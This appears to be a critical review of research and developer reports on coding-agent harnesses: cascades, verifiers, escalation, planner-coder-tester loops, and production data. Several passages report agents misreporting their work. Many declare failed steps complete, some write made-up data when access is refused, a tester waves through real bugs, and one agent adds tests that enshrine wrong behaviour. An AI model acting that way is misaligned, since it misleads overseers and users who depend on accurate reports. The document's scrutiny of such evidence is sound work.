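| Check | Wrong code accepted | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 73 |
| Strict | 5% | 72 |
| Average TeamBench verifier | 49% | 59 |
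| Claude Opus 5.5 as reviewer in BOBA-Bench | 77% | 51 |
| No cascade, large model only | – | 71 |

To solve as many tasks as the large model alone, the cascade needs a check that accepts at most 7% of the wrong code. The rates in the third and fourth rows come from other models and harder-to-spot mistakes, so the exact totals are illustrative. But if a check accepts wrong code at anything close to those rates, the cascade saves money by solving fewer tasks than the large model would.

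*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found similar problems with maths questions. One fixed verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion, presumably because better models make more convincing mistakes. On harder questions, a strong verifier accepted only about 5% of wrong answers, but it sent 46% of all answers to the expensive model, though only 39% were wrong.

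A cascade's own statistics don't reveal these errors, because they count every accepted answer as correct. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, the estimated error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate was between 14% and 32%. The higher values came from retraining the small model on corrections, which made it worse. Without retraining, the true rate stayed near 13%. Measuring the true rate requires testing a sample of accepted answers with an outside check.

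False rejects can also make a fallback look less useful than it is. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) used 300 prompts to ask Llama 3.1 8B for Python code. Many were designed to make it invent package names, which an attacker can register and publish malicious code under. When a detector still flagged a name after one retry, the harness switched to Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model produced code without flagged names in 14 of 85 cases (16%).

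Raj and Sahu recommend falling back to a model from another family, because 84% of the failures recurred within the same family. They did not test such a fallback, and errors in the detector may explain part of the recurrence. Of its 179 flags, 36 were for `pil`, the name correct code uses to import the image library Pillow, so a better model would write the same line and be flagged too. The experiment also checked only package names, so code that passed may not have worked.

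### Should the stronger model start again?

Restarting usually gives better code than continuing the weak model's attempt. The table shows Ganz and colleagues' results for tasks on which the weak model was still working at the switch point, with the average cost per task:

| | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | Cost | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model only | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
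| Strong model only | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Continue with full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Continue with the weak model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Continue with files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
| Discard everything and restart | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

The restart row combines the weak model's cost up to the switch with existing runs of the strong model, so its success rate equals the strong model's by construction. For the Claude pair, restarting had a success rate ten points higher than continuing with the full history, and it cost little more than half as much. Haiku's history was long, so each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary.

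On tasks that were switched from the weak model to the strong one, using the strong model from the start cost less than restarting with it after the switch, and solved as many tasks. Switching saves money overall only if the weak model correctly finishes enough of the other tasks, and this table leaves those out. Ganz and colleagues also switched at fixed points instead of waiting for a failure. Tasks that fail a real check would be harder, and the weak model's work on them would probably be less useful.

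Switching to a stronger model earlier wastes less work. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) let a cheap model take three turns, then used a small trained model to predict whether the cheap model would succeed. If it predicted failure, a stronger model restarted from the original task. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, this gave a better trade-off between cost and solved tasks than predicting from the task description alone. The first turns reveal details that a bug report may omit, such as how many files the bug involves.

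A time limit is a simpler trigger. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that only 18% of failed runs ended soon after success had become impossible. Many failures therefore show up as long runs. But a time limit misses models that give up early, as the weakest model in Fan and colleagues' planning experiment often did, so a harness should also treat an empty patch as a failure.

A stronger model is not always the best response to a failed test. *CodeRescue* (2026) uses a router to choose among a local repair by the cheap model, a new solution from a new plan, and escalation to a stronger model. The most expensive option may fail where a cheaper one would have worked, and for some failures none of the three works.

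### Errors that another model cannot fix

A tool can fail while the model and its provider are working normally. If a data service is briefly unavailable, the agent should retry the call. If the call has an empty argument, the agent should correct it. If the service refuses access, the agent should stop and tell the user, because a stronger model would have the same permissions.

Woo and colleagues found that agents' choices depend on how the harness presents the error. After a temporary failure reported in the ordinary tool result, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. They then added a new user message restating the error and the kind of response it needed. On one benchmark, this raised success on visible tool errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On another benchmark, it made no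 measurable difference.

Removing the failed call from the history could backfire. When an error was impossible to fix, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool result, 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the call stayed in the history and the note followed in a new message.

The paper also includes a small coding test with two Qwen models and six tasks. When a data service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the added message. Without the message, it reported the problem in seven runs and wrote a file of made-up data in the other five. When the service failed only temporarily, the larger model passed all six tasks with the message and three without it, while the smaller model passed two with it and three without it.

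Whichever model it uses, the harness should check whether the first attempt succeeded before automatically retrying a payment or any other action with lasting effects. A call that timed out may still have gone through, so repeating it could charge a customer twice.

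## Do repeated planning, coding and testing cycles help on large projects?

Repeated cycles of planning, coding and testing have produced better software than telling the same agent to keep working, while using a similar number of tokens. The best evidence comes from video games, which were scored more on content and artwork than on correct behaviour. Cycles also raised scores on hidden tests, but about 80% of that gain came in the first cycle, before the planner had seen any test report. No experiment has yet shown how much a separate tester contributes.

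### Why agents fail on long projects

A bug report usually describes one fault in a program that mostly works. Building a whole application also means deciding what to build, in what order, and when it is finished. If the shop asks for a billing system with charges, refunds, vouchers and invoices, the agent may lose track of the early requirements after several hours. It may break working refunds when it adds vouchers, or declare the system complete when the refund button does nothing.

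Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-Step SWE*, measured how often current agents get through this kind of work. Their benchmark has 69 projects with 5 to 15 steps each. In one of them, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then upgrades it through four later versions of the language. Each step allows two to four hours and starts from the code the agent left behind. A project counts as solved only if every step passes its checks, which are mostly hidden. Each model attempted every project four times:

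| Model | Projects solved | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 13.9% |

Of the 69 projects, 38 were not solved by any model. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step, it would solve an eight-step project about 1% of the time (0.568⁸). It does much better than that because the steps it passes tend to be in the same projects.

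Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps after passing the previous one and 14.1% after failing it. Some of this gap exists because projects differ in difficulty, models differ in ability, and most steps also retest earlier features. Zeng and colleagues did not have agents attempt the same steps starting from correct code, so the gap can't show how much harm the earlier mistakes did. BOBA-Bench made that comparison and found that undetected mistakes make later requests harder.

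Agents seldom ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. Zeng and colleagues had a model classify a sample of the agents' final messages. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left.

An agent's claim to have finished a step is therefore weak evidence that the step succeeded. When agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative: 26% of the steps it reported complete without naming a shortcoming failed, compared with 43% of all its steps.

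Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. When building the part of a browser that lays out web pages, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but sized floating elements incorrectly. Only two public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. In successful runs, agents more often checked their code against an independent reference. When implementing TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 built and ran an existing conformance test suite, then fixed the bugs it exposed.

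### How Harness-of-Harness works

These failures suggest a harness that keeps the work going after the coder thinks it is finished, reminds it of the requirements, and has another agent check the result. Yan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, built one on top of existing coding harnesses. Each cycle starts the same harness and model three times, in different roles:

1. The planner reads the requirements and the latest test report, then writes a plan with at most three priorities. The plan also lists working features that the coder must preserve and explains how to check the result.
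2. The coder starts from the existing code and carries out the plan, testing as it goes. It is the only role that may change the project.
3. The tester receives a frozen, read-only copy. It runs the program with ordinary inputs and also inspects the code and logs. It marks a requirement as verified only if a record such as a screenshot or a replay supports it, and lists everything else as a gap.

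With S for the requirements, D for the plan, A for the software and E for the test report, cycle t is:

Dₜ = Plan(S, Eₜ₋₁)

Aₜ = Code(Aₜ₋₁, S, Dₜ)

Eₜ = Test(Aₜ, S, Dₜ)

In the billing system, the first plan might cover charges and refunds. The tester cancels an order and reports that a cent goes missing. Under the second plan, the coder fixes refunds, keeps charges working and adds vouchers.

A single writer avoids the conflicting edits that occur in parallel builds, and freezing the tester's copy ensures that all findings refer to the same version.

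The loop runs for a fixed number of cycles and returns the last version, even if the final test report lists serious faults. Each report can affect only the next cycle, so the tester has no effect on the code produced in the first cycle.

### How much do the cycles add?

Yan and colleagues tested three pairs of harness and model: Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Pi with MiniMax-M3. The table compares an ordinary run with runs of one to three cycles on two of their three benchmarks. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a compiled program with its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. In GameCraft-Bench, it builds a playable game from a written description.

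| Benchmark | Harness | Ordinary run | One cycle | Two cycles | Three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Codex | 60.4 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| | OpenCode | 45.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 57.6 |
| | Pi | 35.8 | 48.7 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
| GameCraft-Bench | Codex | 49.6 | 59.7 | 64.8 | 71.5 |
| | OpenCode | 26.9 | 28.6 | 40.3 | 49.0 |
| | Pi | 42.2 | 49.1 | 55.0 | 58.8 |

ProgramBench is the better measure of correctness. Its score is the average percentage of hidden tests that a program passes, and three cycles raised it by 6.1 to 16.9 points. The increase doesn't show how many more programs, if any, were completely correct.

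Between 76% and 82% of the ProgramBench gain came in the first cycle, before the planner had received any test report. That part of the gain must come from something other than the reports, such as the written plan, the coder's instructions to test after each change, or additional computation. Yan and colleagues do not report token use for ProgramBench. On FrontierSWE, their third benchmark, the first cycle used about 6% more tokens than an ordinary run with Codex and about twice as many as an ordinary run with Pi.

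The game scores kept rising in later cycles, but they measure correctness only in part. A game that doesn't run scores zero. Otherwise the score is:

score = 0.15 × mechanics + 0.35 × content + 0.15 × functional visuals + 0.35 × art

Each part is scored from 0 to 100. Content means the variety of levels, challenges and goals, and functional visuals means how clearly the game shows what is happening. A game that scored 100 for mechanics and 0 for every other part would score 15 overall.

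In *Void Patrol*, a shooter built with Codex, three cycles raised the overall score from 58.6 to 87.8. Its content score rose from 50 after the ordinary run to 90, and its mechanics score rose from 90 to 97. The average gain in mechanics across games was larger, at least 20 points with Codex, 19 with OpenCode and 11 with Pi. The cycles therefore seem to have made the games work better as well as look better.

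FrontierSWE consists of very long tasks, such as rewriting Git in another programming language. Yan and colleagues ran 15 of its 17 tasks. Three cycles of planning, coding and testing raised the average reward from 0.31 to 0.54 with Codex, from 0.23 to 0.31 with OpenCode and from 0.26 to 0.55 with Pi. About 90% of the Codex gain came from four tasks, and the reward on four others stayed at zero for every system in every condition.

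Another reported measure, "dominance", is the share of comparisons a system wins against other systems on the same tasks, with ties counting as half a win. It depends heavily on the opponents. Codex after three cycles scored 71% against a pool that included the two weaker systems, but the same results scored only 39% against a pool of other Codex versions, most of which had gone through more cycles.

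In that second pool, dominance rose to 73% after ten cycles, so later versions tended to beat earlier ones. The figure doesn't measure how much better they were, because even a tiny improvement counts as a full win.

### Cycles compared with simply continuing

Three cycles use more computation than one ordinary run, so Yan and colleagues also let the ordinary Codex agent continue for a second and third pass on the 45 games. The only new instruction was "Continue developing and testing the current game."

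| Passes or cycles | Ordinary agent, score | Tokens (millions) | With cycles, score | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.59 | 59.7 | 2.88 |
| 2 | 55.0 | 4.56 | 64.8 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.33 | 71.5 | 8.41 |

Two cycles scored 6.6 points higher than three ordinary passes and used fewer tokens, so extra computation alone does not explain the advantage. Even a single cycle scored slightly higher than three ordinary passes while using less than half the tokens.

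After that head start, however, the cycles gained no more per token than the ordinary agent did by continuing. From the first pass to the third, the ordinary agent gained 8.7 points using 3.74 million tokens, or 2.3 points per million. The cycles gained 11.8 points using 5.53 million, or 2.1 per million. This comparison slightly disadvantages the cycles, because they started from a better game, which is probably harder to improve.

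The control was also weak. A developer might get much of the benefit without separate roles by telling the ordinary agent to reread the requirements, list what is missing and play the game before stopping. The coder's instructions in Harness-of-Harness also included advice specific to the games, for example that copied artwork counts only if the game visibly uses it. If the ordinary agent did not get the same advice, some of the first-cycle gain may come from that advice rather than planning.

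### Does the separate tester explain the gain?

Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the loop one at a time, again with Codex on the 45 games and three cycles:

| Version | Score | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 71.5 | 8.41 |
| The first plan stays in use for all three cycles | 63.4 | 7.56 |
| The planner never sees the test reports | 65.2 | 7.46 |
| The coder starts from an empty project in every cycle | 63.7 | 11.12 |

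Each change lowered the score by 6 to 8 points. But none of the versions removed the tester or had the coder write its own report. In the third row, the tester still ran, but the planner didn't receive its findings.

The planner in that version wrote every plan from the requirements alone, without information about what the coder had already finished. The 6.3-point loss therefore shows that the planner needs information about the state of the project. A report from the coder might have worked almost as well. To check this, the comparison would need a version in which the coder tests its own work and sends the planner a report in the same format, with the same number of tokens.

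Without test reports, the loop still scored 7.0 points higher than three ordinary passes and used 18% more tokens. With the reports, it scored 13.3 points higher, so at least half of its advantage doesn't depend on the tester's findings.

Each score comes from a single run per game. Averaging over 45 games should limit the effect of luck on the means, but the results for three full cycles are oddly consistent. The three-cycle version scored higher than the two-cycle version on all 45 games, higher than three ordinary passes on all 45, and higher than the three reduced versions in 134 of 135 comparisons. By contrast, scores fell on ten games between the first and second cycles. Every comparison in the table above uses this same set of runs, so repeating them would be a useful check.

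Yan and colleagues tested whether the loop could keep a project going for longer by having Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol build a first-person shooter over 70 cycles. People intervened only to restore network or model access. The agents produced a playable game with a story and three combat areas. They recorded 81 issues and had closed 65 by the end. They had to reopen 17 issues because later changes broke things the tester had already verified. Regressions remained common, but the planner could see them in the issue list. There was no solo run to compare with.

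### Anthropic's planner, coder and tester

In March 2026, Anthropic published a case study of a similar harness for building web applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The planner leaves out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would carry over into everything built on it. The coder, which Anthropic calls the generator, then builds one feature at a time.

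Before starting each feature, the coder proposes what it will build and how to test it. The tester, called the evaluator, can object, and the two revise the proposal until they agree. They agreed on 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games. The tester then opens the running application in a browser and uses it as a customer would. It grades the work on several scales and sends the feature back to the coder if any score is low. The loop in Harness-of-Harness has no such verification gate.

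The tester was too lenient at first. It would find a real bug, conclude that it was unimportant and approve the work. It also tended to test only obvious cases. The engineer who built the harness read the tester's logs, found places where its judgement differed from their own, and changed its instructions. This took several rounds, and the tester still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe two of the faults it caught. One was a logic error affecting the delete key. The other was in the order of the rules that match web addresses to functions, and it had passed the unit tests.

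Anthropic compared the harness with a solo agent on the game-making program, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The solo run took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. In the solo version, the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. The harness's version was playable, although one character overlapped a platform and a wall blocked the way forward.

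The comparison has one run per system, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. The planner also expanded the request to 16 features, so the two systems built different products. For $200, a developer could have paid for 22 solo runs, or told the solo agent that the controls didn't work and let it continue. Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, present the harness as an expensive experiment, not an efficient default.

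The case study is more useful for showing how quickly parts of a harness can become unnecessary. An earlier harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work too soon as its context window filled. The harness therefore had to keep starting fresh sessions with written notes. As stronger models arrived, Anthropic removed some of the structure:

| Part of the harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
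|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions with handover notes | Yes | Removed | Removed |
| One feature at a time | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Planner that writes the specification | No, the user supplied it | Yes | Yes |
| Separate tester | No | After each feature | After the whole build |

The engineer first tried making radical cuts to the harness, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. The engineer kept the planner because the coder built a less ambitious application without it. Anthropic gives no scores for these trials, so the choices rest on the engineer's judgement.

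The simplified harness built a music-production program in about 4 hours for $124. The tester found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture any sound. The cost can't be compared directly with the earlier $200 because the task was different.

Anthropic concludes that a tester is worth its cost only on work the model can't do reliably alone. This fits the earlier finding that review helps most when the model writing the code often fails. It also means a harness tuned for one model needs retesting with the next.

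### A software factory run by one person

A harness that repeats its cycles for weeks also needs a system to schedule runs, keep records and decide which results to trust. Hua describes one, called a software factory, that serves six projects. Hua designed, operates and evaluated it, so the case is mainly useful for showing which problems come up.

Many of the problems came from the factory itself. By October 2026, its log listed about 40 fixes to the platform, most of them for problems in the factory's own machinery. Two schedulers competed for the same machines until Hua added a shared lock. In one experiment, a text-handling bug made the grading script mark some results incorrectly, so Hua had to regrade 40 runs and repeat eight. A developer who adds this layer therefore has another program to debug, and its errors can look like errors in the agents' code.

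Hua also wanted to prevent anyone from forging a test result or reusing it after the code had changed. A separate machine runs the checks and signs a receipt that identifies the exact code and environment. In trials, the system rejected receipts that had expired, had been altered or belonged to a different version. No agent tried to break into the checking machine, and Hua has no data on whether the receipts reduce the number of wrong changes that get through.

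The evidence on code quality is very limited. In the experiment with the grading bug, Hua ran the same model through two interfaces of one coding tool. Each interface succeeded in all 10 attempts at tasks that required code changes, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Hua also gave the factory and an ordinary desktop agent the same real bug to fix, again with the same model. The program kept showing users a request for clarification after they had already given it. The original code failed 18 of 35 server-side checks and 32 of 38 user interface checks, which Hua had written in advance and not shown to either system. Both fixes passed all 73 checks, but one still showed "clarification needed" on a page after the user had answered, because none of the checks covered that case.

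## What do developers report from their own harnesses?

Developers who compare harnesses mostly find small differences in success rates and larger differences in cost. The best-known reports of big gains come from tests that used only a few dozen tasks, used tasks other than coding, or changed the model along with the harness. Teams that use agents in production publish impressive output figures, but they seldom publish defect rates or compare their harness with a solo agent.

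### What developers build

Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications for the software firm Marmelab. The sample consists of projects that call themselves harnesses and popular projects that contain one. The parts they provide are mainly tools, context, memory and control loops. The table sorts the 28 projects with the most GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) by Zaninotto's categories:

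| Kind | Projects in the top 28 | Most popular | Stars | First commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agents | 10 | OpenCode | 208,000 | March 2025 |
| Collections, for example of reusable instructions | 9 | superpowers | 288,000 | October 2025 |
| Building blocks, such as a memory | 8 | cc-switch | 133,000 | August 2025 |
| Orchestrators | 1 | Spec Kit | 137,000 | August 2025 |

Twelve of the 28 projects began in 2026. One of them, ponytail, collected 141,000 stars in about three months. Stars measure attention, and three months is too short to learn much about a project's long-term effect on code.

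Some developers build the full pipeline. SOVA turns bug reports into merged changes using triage, researcher, developer and reviewer agents, and validates each step's output before starting the next. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a single engineer who coordinates four agents, for product analysis, specification, core development and the remaining development. It studies how this changes the team, not how often the code is correct. But most projects seem to configure their agents much more simply. Galster and colleagues found that context files, which hold written instructions for the agent, are often the only mechanism in a repository, and that few repositories define subagents.

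Zaninotto opens with a test in which one model's success rate ranged from 68% to 88% across eight harnesses, and calls it about the only thing anyone has properly measured, but BOBA-Bench and several other experiments also held the model fixed. The test was also small and did not involve writing code, so it is weaker evidence than Zaninotto suggests.

### Seventeen successes against 22

*8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026* (Dash, 2026) reports a test of harnesses on 25 office tasks, such as repairing a recurring calendar event or copying approved invoices from Gmail to a spreadsheet. Its publisher, Composio, makes tools that connect agents to business applications. Each harness ran the model Kimi K3 once on each task, and a script checked the final state of the applications. Oh My Pi passed 22 tasks and Codex passed 17.

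Oh My Pi and Codex attempted the same 25 tasks, so their results can be compared task by task. All eight harnesses passed the same 12 tasks and failed the same three. Oh My Pi passed the other ten, and Codex passed five of those. The two therefore differed on five tasks, and Oh My Pi passed all five. If they were equally good, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 6% of the time (McNemar test, p = 0.0625). Fisher's exact test, which treats the results as two separate samples, puts the chance of a gap this large at about 17%.

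Even that figure is too favourable, because it compares the best and worst of eight harnesses, chosen after the scores were known. Eight harnesses form 28 possible pairs, and the highest and lowest scores will differ by chance even if all the harnesses are equally good.

Dash's counts make it possible to estimate how different. Suppose the harness has no effect, so that each task's passes fall randomly among the eight harnesses. If p is the share of harnesses that passed a task, the standard deviation of one harness's total is:

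√(sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks) = √1.77 ≈ 1.3 tasks

The best and worst of the eight harnesses would then differ by about four tasks on average, and by five or more roughly a third of the time. A test that compares all eight at once (Cochran's Q) gives p = 0.17. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a real harness effect.

Picking the harness with the highest score also makes it look better than it is. Under the same assumption, the top harness would score about two tasks, or 8 percentage points, above the average by luck alone. In practice, the top harness may be better than the rest, but its score probably includes some luck that won't recur.

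A week later, Dash (2026), in *Finding the Best Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash*, repeated the exercise with another model and 30 harder office tasks. Six harnesses appeared in both tests:

| Harness | Kimi K3, 25 tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Oh My Pi | 88% | 57% |
| Hermes | 80% | 50% |
| Claude Code | 76% | 53% |
| Pi | 72% | 67% |
| OpenCode | 72% | 47% |
| Codex | 68% | 53% |

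Pi moved from joint fifth out of eight to first. One reader responded with a post titled *Pi agent is just better*, although Pi led Oh My Pi by three tasks out of 30. Pi also ran with a different reasoning setting and used two model providers. Its new ranking may reflect a better match with DeepSeek, the differences in setup, or luck. One run per task isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

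### Small tests on code

imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* comes closer to the question, because it used 64 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The Belgian research centre ran three harnesses with their default settings and two open models on rented graphics processors. The costs below follow from imec's running times and rental prices:

| Harness | Solved with Qwen3.8-27B | Cost per solved task | Solved with GLM-5.3-Flash | Cost per solved task |
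|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 31 | $0.30 | 33 | $0.69 |
| Claude Code | 33 | $0.31 | 32 | $1.41 |
| Pi | 28 | $0.36 | 32 | $1.41 |

Claude Code and Pi cost twice as much as Codex when run with GLM, for about the same number of solved tasks. imec reports the increase as $0.35 to $0.70 per resolved task, but it divided the cost by all 64 tasks. Pi's true cost would be higher, because imec left out the runs in which one or two of its agents got stuck repeating the same text until they hit a four-hour limit.

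imec concludes that the choice among popular harnesses barely affects success. The data can't quite support that. The widest gap, 33 tasks against 28, is 8 points, and treating the results as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval from −9 to +25 points. A difference of ten points could exist without this test detecting it.

GitHub found similar results with more repeated runs. It compared its Copilot harness with competitors running the same models, at least five times per combination, and nearly all the differences were within the variation between runs. GitHub was testing its own product, but a vendor would rather publish a clear advantage than no clear difference.

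By contrast, *How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, statistically separates the effects of the model and the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. It finds that picking the best harness raises scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. These results could be compatible with those from imec and GitHub, which compared popular, well-developed tools. A public leaderboard probably includes weaker harnesses, so there is more to gain from choosing a good one.

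These comparisons are between whole tools. Bernstein (2026), a program that coordinates several coding agents, runs the project's tests and a style checker after every task and returns failures to the queue. It also routes work among providers and retries failed runs. In a pilot on 25 real bug reports, Bernstein solved 48% and a single agent solved 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.569).

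Bernstein solved 12 tasks and the single agent solved ten. Even if Bernstein solved every task the single agent did plus two more, a paired test would give p = 0.5. The developers would need about 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 8 percentage points, assuming the two systems disagree on one task in five.

Bernstein's developers are unusually careful in reporting their results. They call the effect negligible, say that earlier, larger numbers were not reproducible, and advise people to start with a single agent. However, they also give three structural reasons why single agents fail more, though their pilot did not establish that single agents do.

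Other small tests favour simpler harnesses, but the evidence is no stronger. In Benabderrazak's benchmark of eight harnesses, the two simplest each extracted data from web pages correctly in 9 of 15 cases. A plan-and-execute harness got 6 right and took about seven times as long as the faster of the two. The difference in time is convincing, but a difference of three cases is too small to show that the simpler harnesses are more accurate.

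*The Harness Experiment* compared ten set-ups on one task, choosing a logistics supplier from the data provided. The simplest set-up, a model with no added instructions, scored 0.665 out of 1. A structured prompt of about 200 words scored 0.920. A group of specialised subagents scored 0.815 and used nearly three times as many tokens. Three agents rating the suppliers in parallel scored only 0.440, partly because each used its own scale.

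A model acting as judge assigned the scores. In the first run, it gave the bare model a perfect 1.0, so the experimenter rewrote the scoring guide and told the judge to expect about 0.5 to 0.65 from a bare model. The baseline score therefore partly reflects that instruction. The experiment shows that a clear prompt can be enough for a task whose data fit in one message. It has little bearing on bug fixing, where an agent has to find the relevant facts first.

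### Where the 72.2% figure comes from

A common claim is that teams of agents solve 72.2% of SWE-bench Verified while solo agents solve about 65%. Posts that repeat it tend to describe the models used in the two setups as similar.

The figure comes from Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*. Their team has a manager that decides who works next, a researcher that writes the specification, an engineer that writes the code and a reviewer that must approve it. The manager and the researcher ran on GPT-5, but the engineer and the reviewer ran on GPT-5-Codex, a model specialised for coding. The paper and Benkovich, in *Coding Agent Teams Outperform Solo Agents*, give these comparisons:

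| System | Model | Reasoning setting | Score | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agyn team | GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex | Medium | 72.2% | 361 |
| OpenHands, solo | GPT-5 | High | 71.8% | 359 |
| mini-SWE-agent, solo | GPT-5.2 | High | 71.8% | 359 |
| mini-SWE-agent, solo | GPT-5 | Medium | 65.0% | 325 |

So the baseline used a different model to write code and a much smaller harness, with only a command line and no summarising of old history. The 7.2-point gap combines the effects of the coding model, the tools and the team. The team led OpenHands, another solo agent, by two tasks. That comparison isn't equal either, because OpenHands had a higher reasoning setting, but it shows that a solo agent can reach nearly 72% with a GPT-5 model.

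Benkovich nevertheless writes in the post that the 7.2 points come "purely from the team structure". A reader asked for a test that keeps the review loop but removes the separate roles. The paper doesn't report that test, or one of GPT-5-Codex working alone in the engineer's environment, which would also be a useful control.

Benkovich and Valkov also resumed some interrupted runs from the partial work already done. When outdated automatic checks kept derailing the agents, they told the agents to give those checks less weight. Both steps are reasonable for a developer, but Benkovich and Valkov don't mention giving the solo agents equivalent help.

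Verdent, which sells a coding agent, tested its review subagent by switching it off. The subagent raised pass@3 on SWE-bench Verified by about 0.5%, or roughly two or three tasks. The effect on a single attempt might be larger, because pass@3 already allows three attempts, which leaves fewer failures for a reviewer to fix.

### What happens in production

According to a summary on yage.ai, OpenAI described in February 2026 how three people used Codex to build an internal product with about a million lines of code in five months. They wrote none of the code by hand. This shows that a small team can produce a lot of software by working on the agents' environment instead of the code. But a line count doesn't measure defects, and no second team built the same product without the harness for comparison.

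Microsoft's .NET team has published more detailed data from ten months of using GitHub's Copilot coding agent on its main repository. According to daily.dev's summary, the agent opened 878 pull requests (proposed changes), and the team merged 535 of them. Microsoft reports a success rate of 67.9%, which excludes 90 requests that were still open. Including those, the team merged 60.9%.

The agent completed 41.7% of requests successfully before the team wrote proper setup instructions, and about 71% afterwards. Setup instructions are a very simple harness component, but they could plausibly have this effect, since an agent that can't build the project can't test its changes. However, the team also changed which tasks it assigned over the ten months. Cleanup tasks succeeded 84.7% of the time and performance tasks 54.5%, so a shift towards easier work would raise the overall rate even if the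 harness hadn't improved.

Microsoft warns against comparing these results with those of human developers, because people keep the complex work for themselves. It also tracks how often the team later reverts a merged change, which is closer to a measure of defects but leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

The work has also moved from writing code to reviewing it. About two thirds of the lines the agent added were test code, and those tests sometimes treated incorrect behaviour as correct. LeadDev's account of the same team's experience in 2025 includes an early example, in which the agent blocked one symptom of a bug without finding the cause, then added tests for the block. The team did not merge the change.

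Smaller firms report mixed results too. create.pt asked Copilot to use several subagents on a large job. Copilot started four, changed about 58,000 lines and hit a 59-minute limit. One prompt grew to 530,706 tokens, although the model's limit was 64,000. A narrower request, to keep one function's memory use below a fixed limit, succeeded in 53 minutes with fewer than 1,000 changed lines. The jobs were so different that the subagents may not explain the results, but the second job had a clear test of success.

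*Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025) reports that agents can accomplish a lot in complex codebases when developers carefully control what the model sees. *Agentic Software* (2026) cites a company pilot by Kumar and Ramagopal in which coordinated agents cut the time to find the cause of a fault by 93% across more than 20 debugging workflows. The figure doesn't show how often the agents found the right cause or whether the fixes worked.

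Production reports often use merging as a stand-in for correctness. A careful maintainer can be stricter than hidden tests. When METR (2026) asked maintainers to review agents' fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, they would have rejected many of them. (The agents got only one attempt, while human contributors can usually respond to comments.)

But often no careful maintainer reviews the code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from public repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. Only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author, although the report's headline is that most still pass a human. The median time to merge Devin's changes was 1.82 hours with review and 20 minutes without. A high merge rate can therefore result from good code, lenient review or no review.

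### Why published results lean towards success

Developers have little reason to write about a new harness that makes no difference. Suppose 20 teams each add a useless component and test it on 25 tasks, and in each test the old and new versions get different results on five tasks. The chance that the new version does better on at least four of those five is 6/32, or 19%, so about four of the 20 teams would see a gain of at least 12 percentage points. If only those four publish, readers will find four honest, independent reports of a large improvement.

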